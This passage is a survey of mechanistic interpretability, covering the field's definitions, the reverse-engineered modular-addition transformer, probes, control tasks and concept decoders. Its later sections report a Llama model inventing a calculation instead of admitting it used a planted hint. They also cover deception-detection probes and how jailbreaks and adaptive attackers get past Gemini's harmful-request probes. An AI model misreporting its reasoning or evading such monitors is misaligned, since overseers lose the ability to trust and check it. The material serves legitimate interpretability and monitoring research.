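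It does show that the organisers had become stricter about research conduct. They would accept inconclusive results from researchers who documented the weaknesses of their work, but would reject papers that played down or left out significant limitations. They also planned to judge whether others could reproduce the results. These conditions probably affected what the workshop accepted at least as much as the wider definition of the field did.

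Most of the 2024 organisers were still involved when the wording changed. According to the programme NeurIPS published, five of the seven were among the twelve organisers in 2025. The new organisers included Wiegreffe, who had criticised the field's vocabulary a year earlier, and Julius Adebayo, whose 2018 paper had helped make people distrust saliency maps.

On the same programme, another workshop's organisers described mechanistic interpretability more narrowly. They called their own subject cognitive interpretability and placed it between behavioural evaluation and mechanistic interpretability, as cognitive science lies between behaviour and neurons. In their view, an account of the steps a model takes to solve a problem need not be mechanistic, because it may describe high-level processes without naming any component. But a paper that identified those steps from the model's activations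 would also have suited the mechanistic interpretability workshop.

More than 600 people attended the 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third workshop, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. They described the field as "the study of how neural networks function", without mentioning algorithms or internals, and planned a debate between pragmatic and ambitious researchers. The 2025 attendance figure and the 2024 count of accepted papers measure different things, so they do not give a rate of growth.

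The 2026 wording is too broad to separate mechanistic interpretability from other research. On the day of the workshop, ICML also held one on the science of scaling, where researchers looked for a mathematical explanation of why a model's performance improves so regularly with more parameters, data and computing power. That is a study of how neural networks function, but it had different organisers and nobody called it mechanistic interpretability. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno were writing a short abstract for a general audience, and probably never meant one line of it to settle which papers belonged. The call for papers in the workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) does not settle this either. It invited submissions on "all aspects of mechanistic interpretability", from methods and tools to theory, which helps only readers who already know what the term covers.

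Organisers have good reasons to invite more people than their definition covers. A critic of circuits may be the person circuit researchers most need to hear, and a software library helps everyone without being a finding about any model. The three calls are therefore good evidence of whom the community wanted at the workshops, but little evidence that it had changed its mind about what a mechanism is. They also contain no argument for one definition over another. Such an argument would have to show that the studies a definition includes share something important, such as a standard of evidence, that the excluded studies lack. Saphra and Wiegreffe at least attempt this with their narrow technical sense, which requires a causal claim about what happens between input and output.

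Others still used the older definition in 2026. The *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) at ECIR, an information retrieval conference, described mechanistic interpretability as a research area within the broader interpretability community that tries to reverse-engineer a model's components.

### "Ambitious mech interp"

In mid-2026, a user of the forum LessWrong posted a short guide for newcomers reading old posts about AI safety. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* gives two examples of terms that have changed meaning. "Mech interp" used to mean reverse engineering, as in papers from late 2022 and early 2023 that the post quotes. It now means any technique that looks at weights or activations to understand, explain or predict a model's behaviour. Reverse engineering is now called "ambitious mech interp", and the broader set of techniques used to be called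 "transparency techniques". The writer thought the change reasonable.

A commenter asked whether people apply the term "mechanistic interpretability" to things like linear probes, which have nothing to do with mechanisms, and wrote that "if so, that seems perverse". The commenter would reserve the term for the study of mechanisms by which a trained network computes something useful, and would use "interpretability" or "white-box techniques" for reading weights and activations in general. The commenter conceded that it matters more for technical terms to be unambiguous than sensible, and said they were not a practitioner. Someone replied that people do use the term that way, and linked to the posters from the 2026 workshop.

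One post and a few comments can't establish how a field uses its terms, and the dates oversimplify the change. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already reported in 2024 that many recent papers used the broad technical sense, so the change was well under way before the wider calls of 2025 and 2026. Some researchers do use the new name for the older activity. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, a summary of a workshop held in April, describes a research programme called Physics Inspired Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability. Its organisers contrast it with "standard interpretability", which they take to include probing and steering.

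"Ambitious" is already ambiguous too. In the post, it means what "reverse engineering" used to mean, which covers induction heads. The commenter would reserve it for following a computation from raw input to final output and understanding every step, which is close to the strict causal standard that induction heads fail. A researcher who claims an ambitious result in 2026 could therefore mean that they have explained one component or the whole computation.

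In the post's example, some earlier writers predicted that mechanistic interpretability would let people detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. If they meant reverse engineering, they were predicting that researchers would be able to read a model's algorithm and find the deception in it. Under the newer meaning of the term, a probe that raises an alarm when a model is being deceptive would also fulfil the prediction, even if nobody could say how the model came to deceive.

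## Reverse engineering a network that adds

A small transformer that adds two numbers is probably the clearest example of reverse engineering in the narrow sense. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it and reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully recovered its algorithm.

The network does addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. A sum that passes 112 starts again from 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The input is two numbers and an equals sign, and the output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network has a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 hidden units, and about 226,000 weights in total. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest.

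### Grokking

Early in training, the network memorised its examples, so it answered the training questions correctly but did badly on unseen questions. Thousands more passes through the same examples changed little, but after about 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, also in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks.

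Grokking depends on the training conditions. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, their networks did not grok. With enough training examples, the error on seen and unseen questions fell together, without a delay.

### The algorithm

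The network places numbers on a circle and adds them by turning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), which uses the network as a case study, describes the idea as representing numbers by rotations and then combining the rotations. A frequency k fixes how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. The angle is w = 360° × k/P, where P is 113 for this network. For inputs a and b, the calculation has four steps:

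1. The embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
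   Because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, the network can keep them as weights.
4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies, and the total is the score for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when a + b − c is a multiple of P, which means c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer should be 2. At frequency 1 each step is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The identities in step 2 give:

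cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809
sin(w(a+b)) = (−0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = 0.588

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is where 2 sits. The two angles add up to 504°, and the full turn of 360° drops out without any separate step to subtract 5. Step 3 then gives answer 2 a score of (−0.809 × −0.809) + (0.588 × 0.588) = 1, and answer 3 a score of (−0.809 × −0.809) + (0.588 × −0.588) = 0.309. The scores for all five answers, at frequencies 1 and 2, are:

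| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but adding the second widens its lead from 0.69 to 2.5. With 113 numbers on the circle, extra frequencies matter much more, because at any one frequency some wrong answer scores within 0.002 of the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number one above it would score about −2.

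### The evidence

If this account is right, the embedding should consist of a few waves. Nanda and colleagues checked with a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a sequence of numbers contains. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any notable strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. The output weights read almost entirely from ten directions in the MLP's activations, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations matched cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), as step 2 requires.

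The account also holds for most of the individual hidden units. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula with the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activation. When the researchers replaced these units' activations with the values from the formulas, accuracy did not change and the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, rose by only 3%.

They then removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest seems to have been noise. When they instead removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

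The same interventions show that the network formed its circuit for addition well before the jump in test accuracy known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues computed two measures on versions of the network saved during training. Restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies. Excluded loss is its error on the training questions when those frequencies are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was answering from memory. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was starting to rely on the five frequencies, although its test results hardly changed. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay removed the memorised answers and accuracy on unseen questions jumped.

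Training dynamics are now studied as a separate subject, but here the researchers had to reverse engineer the finished network first, because only then did they know which five frequencies to track. For the same reason, they could not have used their measures to predict when the jump would come. They also acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

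### Decompose, describe, validate

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the description. If a test fails, they change the decomposition or the description.

For the adding network, the useful parts were the frequencies. Frequency 14, for example, has a group of 44 hidden units. The list of trigonometric steps describes the computation, and the removals and replacements validate that description. Decomposition was easier than usual because most units served a single frequency. In larger models, where many units are polysemantic, researchers have had to look for other parts, for instance with sparse autoencoders.

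Sharkey and colleagues also use this network to argue that reverse engineering is necessary. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. Someone who searched the network for those steps would not have found waves on a circle. Sharkey and colleagues use the term concept-based interpretability for methods, such as probing, that start from a list of human concepts and look for the parts of a network that match.

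*Open Problems* nevertheless counts concept-based work as mechanistic interpretability, which it defines as research into the mechanisms behind a network's ability to generalise. Its examples include Zou and colleagues' paper on representation engineering, which the organisers of the 2024 workshop had called non-mechanistic. Nanda, one of those organisers, also co-wrote *Open Problems*, though the review warns that it may not reflect any individual author's views. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka stay closer to the narrow definition. They define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand, but admit that most current research covers only parts of that goal.

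### What makes an explanation mechanistic

A researcher could follow all three steps and still produce a poor explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it produces, which must meet four conditions:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself and not the larger system around it, such as the rule for picking a word from the network's probabilities or the tools a chatbot can use. For the adding network, this means explaining the 113 scores. Reading a language model's written reasoning would be a system-level method.
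- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network. The cosine at frequency 14 qualifies, because it corresponds to a direction in the MLP's activations. As a contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), which explains grokking by the relative efficiency of a memorising circuit and a generalising one. They consider efficiency a hypothesised quantity that may help people to predict what happens without being something inside the network.
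- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. A correlation, a general law or a statement of what a part is for would not be enough.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that could turn out wrong. The account of the adding network predicts that removing frequency 14 will do damage and removing frequency 20 will not.

The causal condition comes from philosophers of science, who have long discussed what makes an explanation mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who describe mechanistic explanation as "explaining why by explaining how". This means identifying the parts of a system, how they are arranged and how they interact to produce the phenomenon.

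The adding network meets this condition better than almost any other, but perhaps not completely. Step 2 needs products of sines and cosines, and a ReLU does not multiply. Nanda and colleagues show that most hidden units behave approximately as if they contained such products, but they do not derive the products from the weights, and 79 units do not fit the formulas well. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) accepts that the network uses these waves but says that fully understanding how transformers do modular addition remains difficult, especially in theory.

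How much this gap matters depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only to a given precision. An account that covers 95% of the variation in the scores is precise enough to explain grokking. Guaranteeing that the network never makes a mistake would need a more precise account, though there are only 12,769 possible questions, so testing them all is easy.

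They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. The human method of adding and then subtracting 113 is behaviourally faithful because it gives the same answers as the network. It is not explanatorily faithful, which would also require its intermediate steps to match the network's activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define interpretability much more broadly than mechanistic interpretability. They call it the "strange science", the attempt to understand neural networks by observation, conjecture and experiment, as natural scientists study the weather. It is strange because the objects are mathematical and people made them, yet researchers still need experiments to understand them. On this view, work on circuit efficiency is interpretability even though it is not mechanistic, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say explicitly that non-mechanistic work can be useful.

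### Other algorithms and other explanations

Like networks A and B, networks that learn modular addition can use different algorithms. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues called the method above the "clock", found that some networks learn another, which they called the "pizza", and showed that a single network can run several algorithms in parallel. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks without attention need not use the trigonometric identities.

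This doesn't count against the narrow definition, which calls for an explanation of a particular network, but it limits what anyone can conclude from one success. Someone who has explained one network that adds still has to check whether the next one works the same way. Even if they find the clock algorithm in it, the network may also use the pizza algorithm.

Researchers' findings also depend on their method of analysis. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. A transform suited to multiplication showed that the network converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2². Adding the exponents gives 2⁵ = 32, which leaves the same remainder as 3 × 4 = 12 when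 divided by 5, namely 2.

More troublingly, several incompatible explanations might pass the same tests on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. The researchers asked which kind of method the network used and where it carried out each step.

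The network was small enough for researchers to test every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might implement each one. A placement passed if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 placements altogether.

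As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow them to one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a single ideal explanation of its behaviour. The XOR results don't refute this, but they show that common tests, including causal ones, may not be able to identify that explanation. The adding network probably allows fewer competing explanations than the XOR network. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added in training, and each logical step only needs to separate the activations into two groups. An explanation of the adding network has to predict the sizes of activations over thousands of inputs. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one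 network on several logical tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. But nobody has searched the adding network exhaustively for competing explanations, so the current one is well supported but not proven to be the only one.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may need only an explanation that works. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. But two incompatible explanations with perfect scores are a problem for someone who wants to know what the network is really doing.

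### Hundreds of weights and no full explanation

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks, as a challenge to ambitious interpretability. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training sets). The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand has 32. They worked hard on one with 432 but could not fully explain it, and the adding network has more than 500 times as many parameters as that one.

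ARC's stricter standard accounts for part of the difference. For ARC, explaining a model means working out its accuracy from its weights, without running it on samples. ARC measures, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained (one bit is the surprise of one coin toss). It considers the understanding full if the total is at most the number of bits of selection that training put into the model.

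The simplest model ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers in sequence. Its task is to identify the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions, with the model linear in each, and compared the weights on the two numbers. This gave an estimated error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, and a total surprise of about 40 bits. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of trials to be as precise.

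The model with 432 parameters does the same task for ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers found that five of its 16 hidden units keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest number so far with one left out. They used this idea to build a model by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units have dense connections that the researchers couldn't untangle, and they couldn't use what they knew to estimate the trained model's accuracy well.

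By the standards of Sharkey and colleagues, this would be a respectable partial result, because it decomposes the network and describes several of the parts. ARC regards the explanation as incomplete by its own standard. Nanda and colleagues have not met ARC's standard either, because they also did not derive their network's accuracy from its weights, but ARC lists modular addition among earlier attempts at full understanding. ARC argues that researchers who hope to understand language models completely should first be able to do so for models of this size, since language models can easily do the same tasks. It calls its own approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability, because it wants an automatic estimation method and does not require a person to understand the result.

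### The objection from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think mechanistic interpretability is probably a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, they compare large AI models to the weather and the brain. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron, because the patterns that matter in complex systems appear at a higher level.

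They also argue that a large model can't be explained briefly without leaving something out. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation will tend to leave out rare cases, where the risks often are.

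The adding network fits this argument well. Its algorithm takes only a few lines to write down, but so does modular addition itself. A single line of code could replace all 226,000 weights, whereas no such line exists for writing a contract. However, an explanation does not have to replace the model or fit into a paragraph. A short account of how a model does one thing can be correct even if nobody could summarise everything the model does.

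Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. One of their better examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, DeepMind researchers found a group of units involved in one task, but their explanation held up less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite saliency maps too, but these fall outside the narrow definition.

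The article objects to reverse engineering from small parts upwards and recommends representation engineering instead, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Sharkey and colleagues count that method as mechanistic interpretability, so someone could accept the objection and still work in the field as they define it.

The closest thing to a reply is the principle of explanatory optimism, an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi had set out shortly before, without mentioning Hendrycks. Its weaker form holds that, given enough time, good explanations and helpful tools, people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of systems that have learned to explain some part of the world. On this view, an explanation need not fit into short-term memory. The principle would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms.

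Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede part of the case about complexity by accepting that low-level explanations may never add up to higher-level ones. They present their principle as a conjecture that the field depends on, without arguing that it is true. They say that mechanistic researchers should consider working on something else if the principle is convincingly disproved.

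## Reading activations with probes and text decoders

Reading a piece of information out of a model is much easier than recovering the algorithm that uses it. A probe reads a specific piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Text decoders, which are newer, also read activations but produce sentences as output. Neither tool shows how the model computes its output.

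### A probe in two dimensions

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the weighted sum w·h, plus b, into a number between 0 and 1, which the researcher reads as the probability that the property is present. Training adjusts w and b by gradient descent and leaves the model's own weights alone.

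Suppose a layer had only two activations, and a researcher recorded them for four statements and trained a probe with w = (2, 1) and b = −5:

| Statement | True? | h | w·h + b | p | h after removing direction w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | (0.2, −0.4) |
| Paris is in Spain | No | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Whales are mammals | Yes | (2, 4) | 3 | 0.95 | (−1.2, 2.4) |
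| Whales are fish | No | (0, 2) | −3 | 0.05 | (−0.8, 1.6) |

The probe classifies all four statements correctly, but the model may not use truth for anything. Suppose the later layers use only the quantity h₁ − 2h₂. Its values for the four statements are 1, −1, −6 and −4, and no cut-off separates the true statements from the false ones. In that case truth is decodable, meaning a probe can predict it from the activations, but the later layers do not use it.

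The last column shows how to test for this. Subtracting (w·h / w·w) × w from each activation removes its component along w, so the probe now gives every statement the same score. The subtraction doesn't change h₁ − 2h₂, so the model's output stays the same. If the later layers used h₁ + h₂ instead, the value for the first statement would fall from 4 to −0.2, and the output could change.

### Control tasks

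Even the claim that the information is in the activations needs checking, because a probe with enough weights can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They took the standard task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, and made a control version by giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with the control task, so a probe has to memorise each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

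On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one's selectivity was only 4.5 points, against 26 for the linear one. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

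But the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that the same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputed the assumption that success on a random task can only come from the probe. Its own method scored 74.5% on a control task. By that measure, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

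Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognising how early a state came. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

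### Removing what the probe found

A selective probe still doesn't show that the model uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from the activations of BERT, which predicts words in a sentence, to test whether the model used them. A property can lie along many directions, so they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of random directions.

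| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find phrase boundaries quite well, but removing them did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using them in an earlier layer. BERT predicted words so accurately here because it could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did.

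The large drop for part of speech was partly an artefact of the method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that the old procedure damaged unrelated information. For a finer set of 45 parts of speech, it needed 765 projections (each removing one direction) and cut word-prediction accuracy to 14.6%. But 765 random projections cut it to 4.9%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT uses part of speech. LEACE, a newer method, needed only 45 projections and cut accuracy to 71.0%, while 45 random projections left it at 94.0%. For the 12 broad classes, LEACE reduced accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study. BERT does seem to use part of speech, but much less than the first experiment suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test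 for phrase boundaries, partly because the data were unavailable.

LEACE guarantees only that no linear probe can detect the property afterwards. In the example with four statements, h₁ − 2h₂ is still 1 and −6 for the true statements and −1 and −4 for the false ones. The values for the false statements lie between those for the true ones, so a nonlinear probe could still distinguish them, and so could the later layers of a model.

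### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability researchers often describe one kind of evidence in words that only a stronger kind would justify. They sort claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Their example is a model that refuses some requests:

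| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
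| For one prompt that got past the model, a particular change would have made it refuse | That claim about that prompt | The same claim about other prompts |

A probe can't show that the activations it reads cause a model to refuse a prompt, because something computed earlier may affect both. For example, earlier layers might detect that a prompt is about weapons. That information could appear in the activations the probe reads and cause the refusal by another route.

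This standard is stricter than common usage. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode a property, whereas Joshi and colleagues would say only that the property is decodable. The difference matters in practice because a probe that relies on a correlated property may stop working on inputs where the correlation fails. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that in pragmatic interpretability, success on a chosen task doesn't show when the method will succeed elsewhere, and they think causal assumptions can help determine this.

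### Probes in use

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model check every request could double the cost of a service. A probe adds almost no cost because it reuses activations that Gemini already computes.

The simplest version gives each token a linear score and averages the scores, which works badly for long prompts. Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 2, but in a prompt of 100 it is −0.4, so the probe misses the request. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected passes the activations through a small MLP and then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens,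 which would be 5 for both prompts in this example.

Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of requests with intermediate probe scores to Flash reduced errors further, though the error bars were wide. The work informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini, but it did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

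These probes are no longer linear, so by the reasoning behind control tasks they are weaker evidence of what Gemini's activations contain. This hardly matters for a filter, because Google needs the right decision regardless of whether Gemini or the probe computed it.

Nanda, who reverse engineered the adding network and co-wrote the Gemini paper, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast, "I have become a big convert to probes." He called them simple, boring and effective. The interviewer mentioned an experiment in which probes detected harmful requests 99.9% of the time, including in unfamiliar jailbreaks. Nanda warned that this figure would impress people more than it should, because few attackers had yet had a chance to try to defeat a probe.

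He also said the probes worked because a jailbroken model still represents a request as harmful, but this no longer leads it to refuse. A probe supports this explanation only by showing that harmfulness is still decodable. The claim that the jailbreak breaks the link between representing harm and refusing is causal, so by the standard of Joshi and colleagues it would need evidence from an intervention.

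Deception has been harder to detect than harmful requests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probes pick up spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest answers. A single improved probe raised AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108, so that figure is closer to an upper limit.

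Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, is more optimistic, but about a different problem: whether probes still work when the writing style changes. Probes trained the ordinary way on Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile to such changes, but training them on varied styles raised their average AUROC on unfamiliar styles to about 0.98. The two results are compatible, since a probe could handle every style of one kind of lie and still miss another kind.

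White-box access does not always give probes an advantage over black-box monitors. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect sabotage and deception, reports that direct comparisons have given mixed results. Probes did as well or better on many tasks, but in one study white-box tools did not help an AI agent audit other models.

### Predictive concept decoders

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that reads activations and accepts questions in English. Its encoder compares each token's activations with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 with the highest scores. Its decoder, a lightly retrained copy of the model under study, receives only those concepts and a question, and writes an answer. The encoder never receives the question, so the question cannot affect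 which concepts it keeps.

Most of the training needed no labels. The researchers cut web text into passages of 48 tokens and fed the first 32 to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The encoder compressed the activations from tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16 tokens. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model had inferred about a user, such as their marital status, and tested it on age and gender, which they had left out of the training questions.

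They scored the encoder separately. One language model described each concept from examples of text where it was active, and another used the description to predict where else it would be active. More accurate predictions gave a higher score.

In one test they asked Llama for a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation, whereas the decoder tended to report the hint. In another, they disguised dangerous requests as part of a dream. The decoder identified the harmful action in half of these cases, while every other method did so in less than 30%.

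The list of concepts lets a person check an answer, but it can also lower accuracy. In one version of the reader, the researchers removed the list and gave the decoder the activations directly. That version did best on the secret hints, but nobody could trace its answers to particular concepts.

When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder surprisingly mentioned legal liability about half the time. A check of the model's most active concepts found one whose description mentioned legal contexts in 48 of 50 cases. But that description also mentions full stops, so the concept may well be active on harmless prompts too.

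The other answer concerned Llama's tendency to treat 9.11 as greater than 9.9. The decoder's text mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. The evidence for this explanation is stronger than for the explanation of the refusals, because other researchers had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake. No similar intervention supports the explanation of the refusals.

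Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, makes the general case for such readers in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He thinks pragmatic researchers underrate how much networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious programme is indirect and may be impossible. He proposes training AI assistants on tasks that require knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions, and making them report what they learn in a form people can use. He argues that an assistant trained with enough data and computing power should come to understand the model completely, which would satisfy the ambitious camp, and that its answers to particular questions would satisfy the pragmatic one.

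However, many ambitious researchers want people to understand the model, and an assistant could predict it perfectly while people understood only the few answers they had asked for. To address this, Steinhardt proposes rewarding assistants for explanations that help people make correct predictions themselves. This would test people's understanding more directly than the assistant's own accuracy does.

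### Natural language autoencoders

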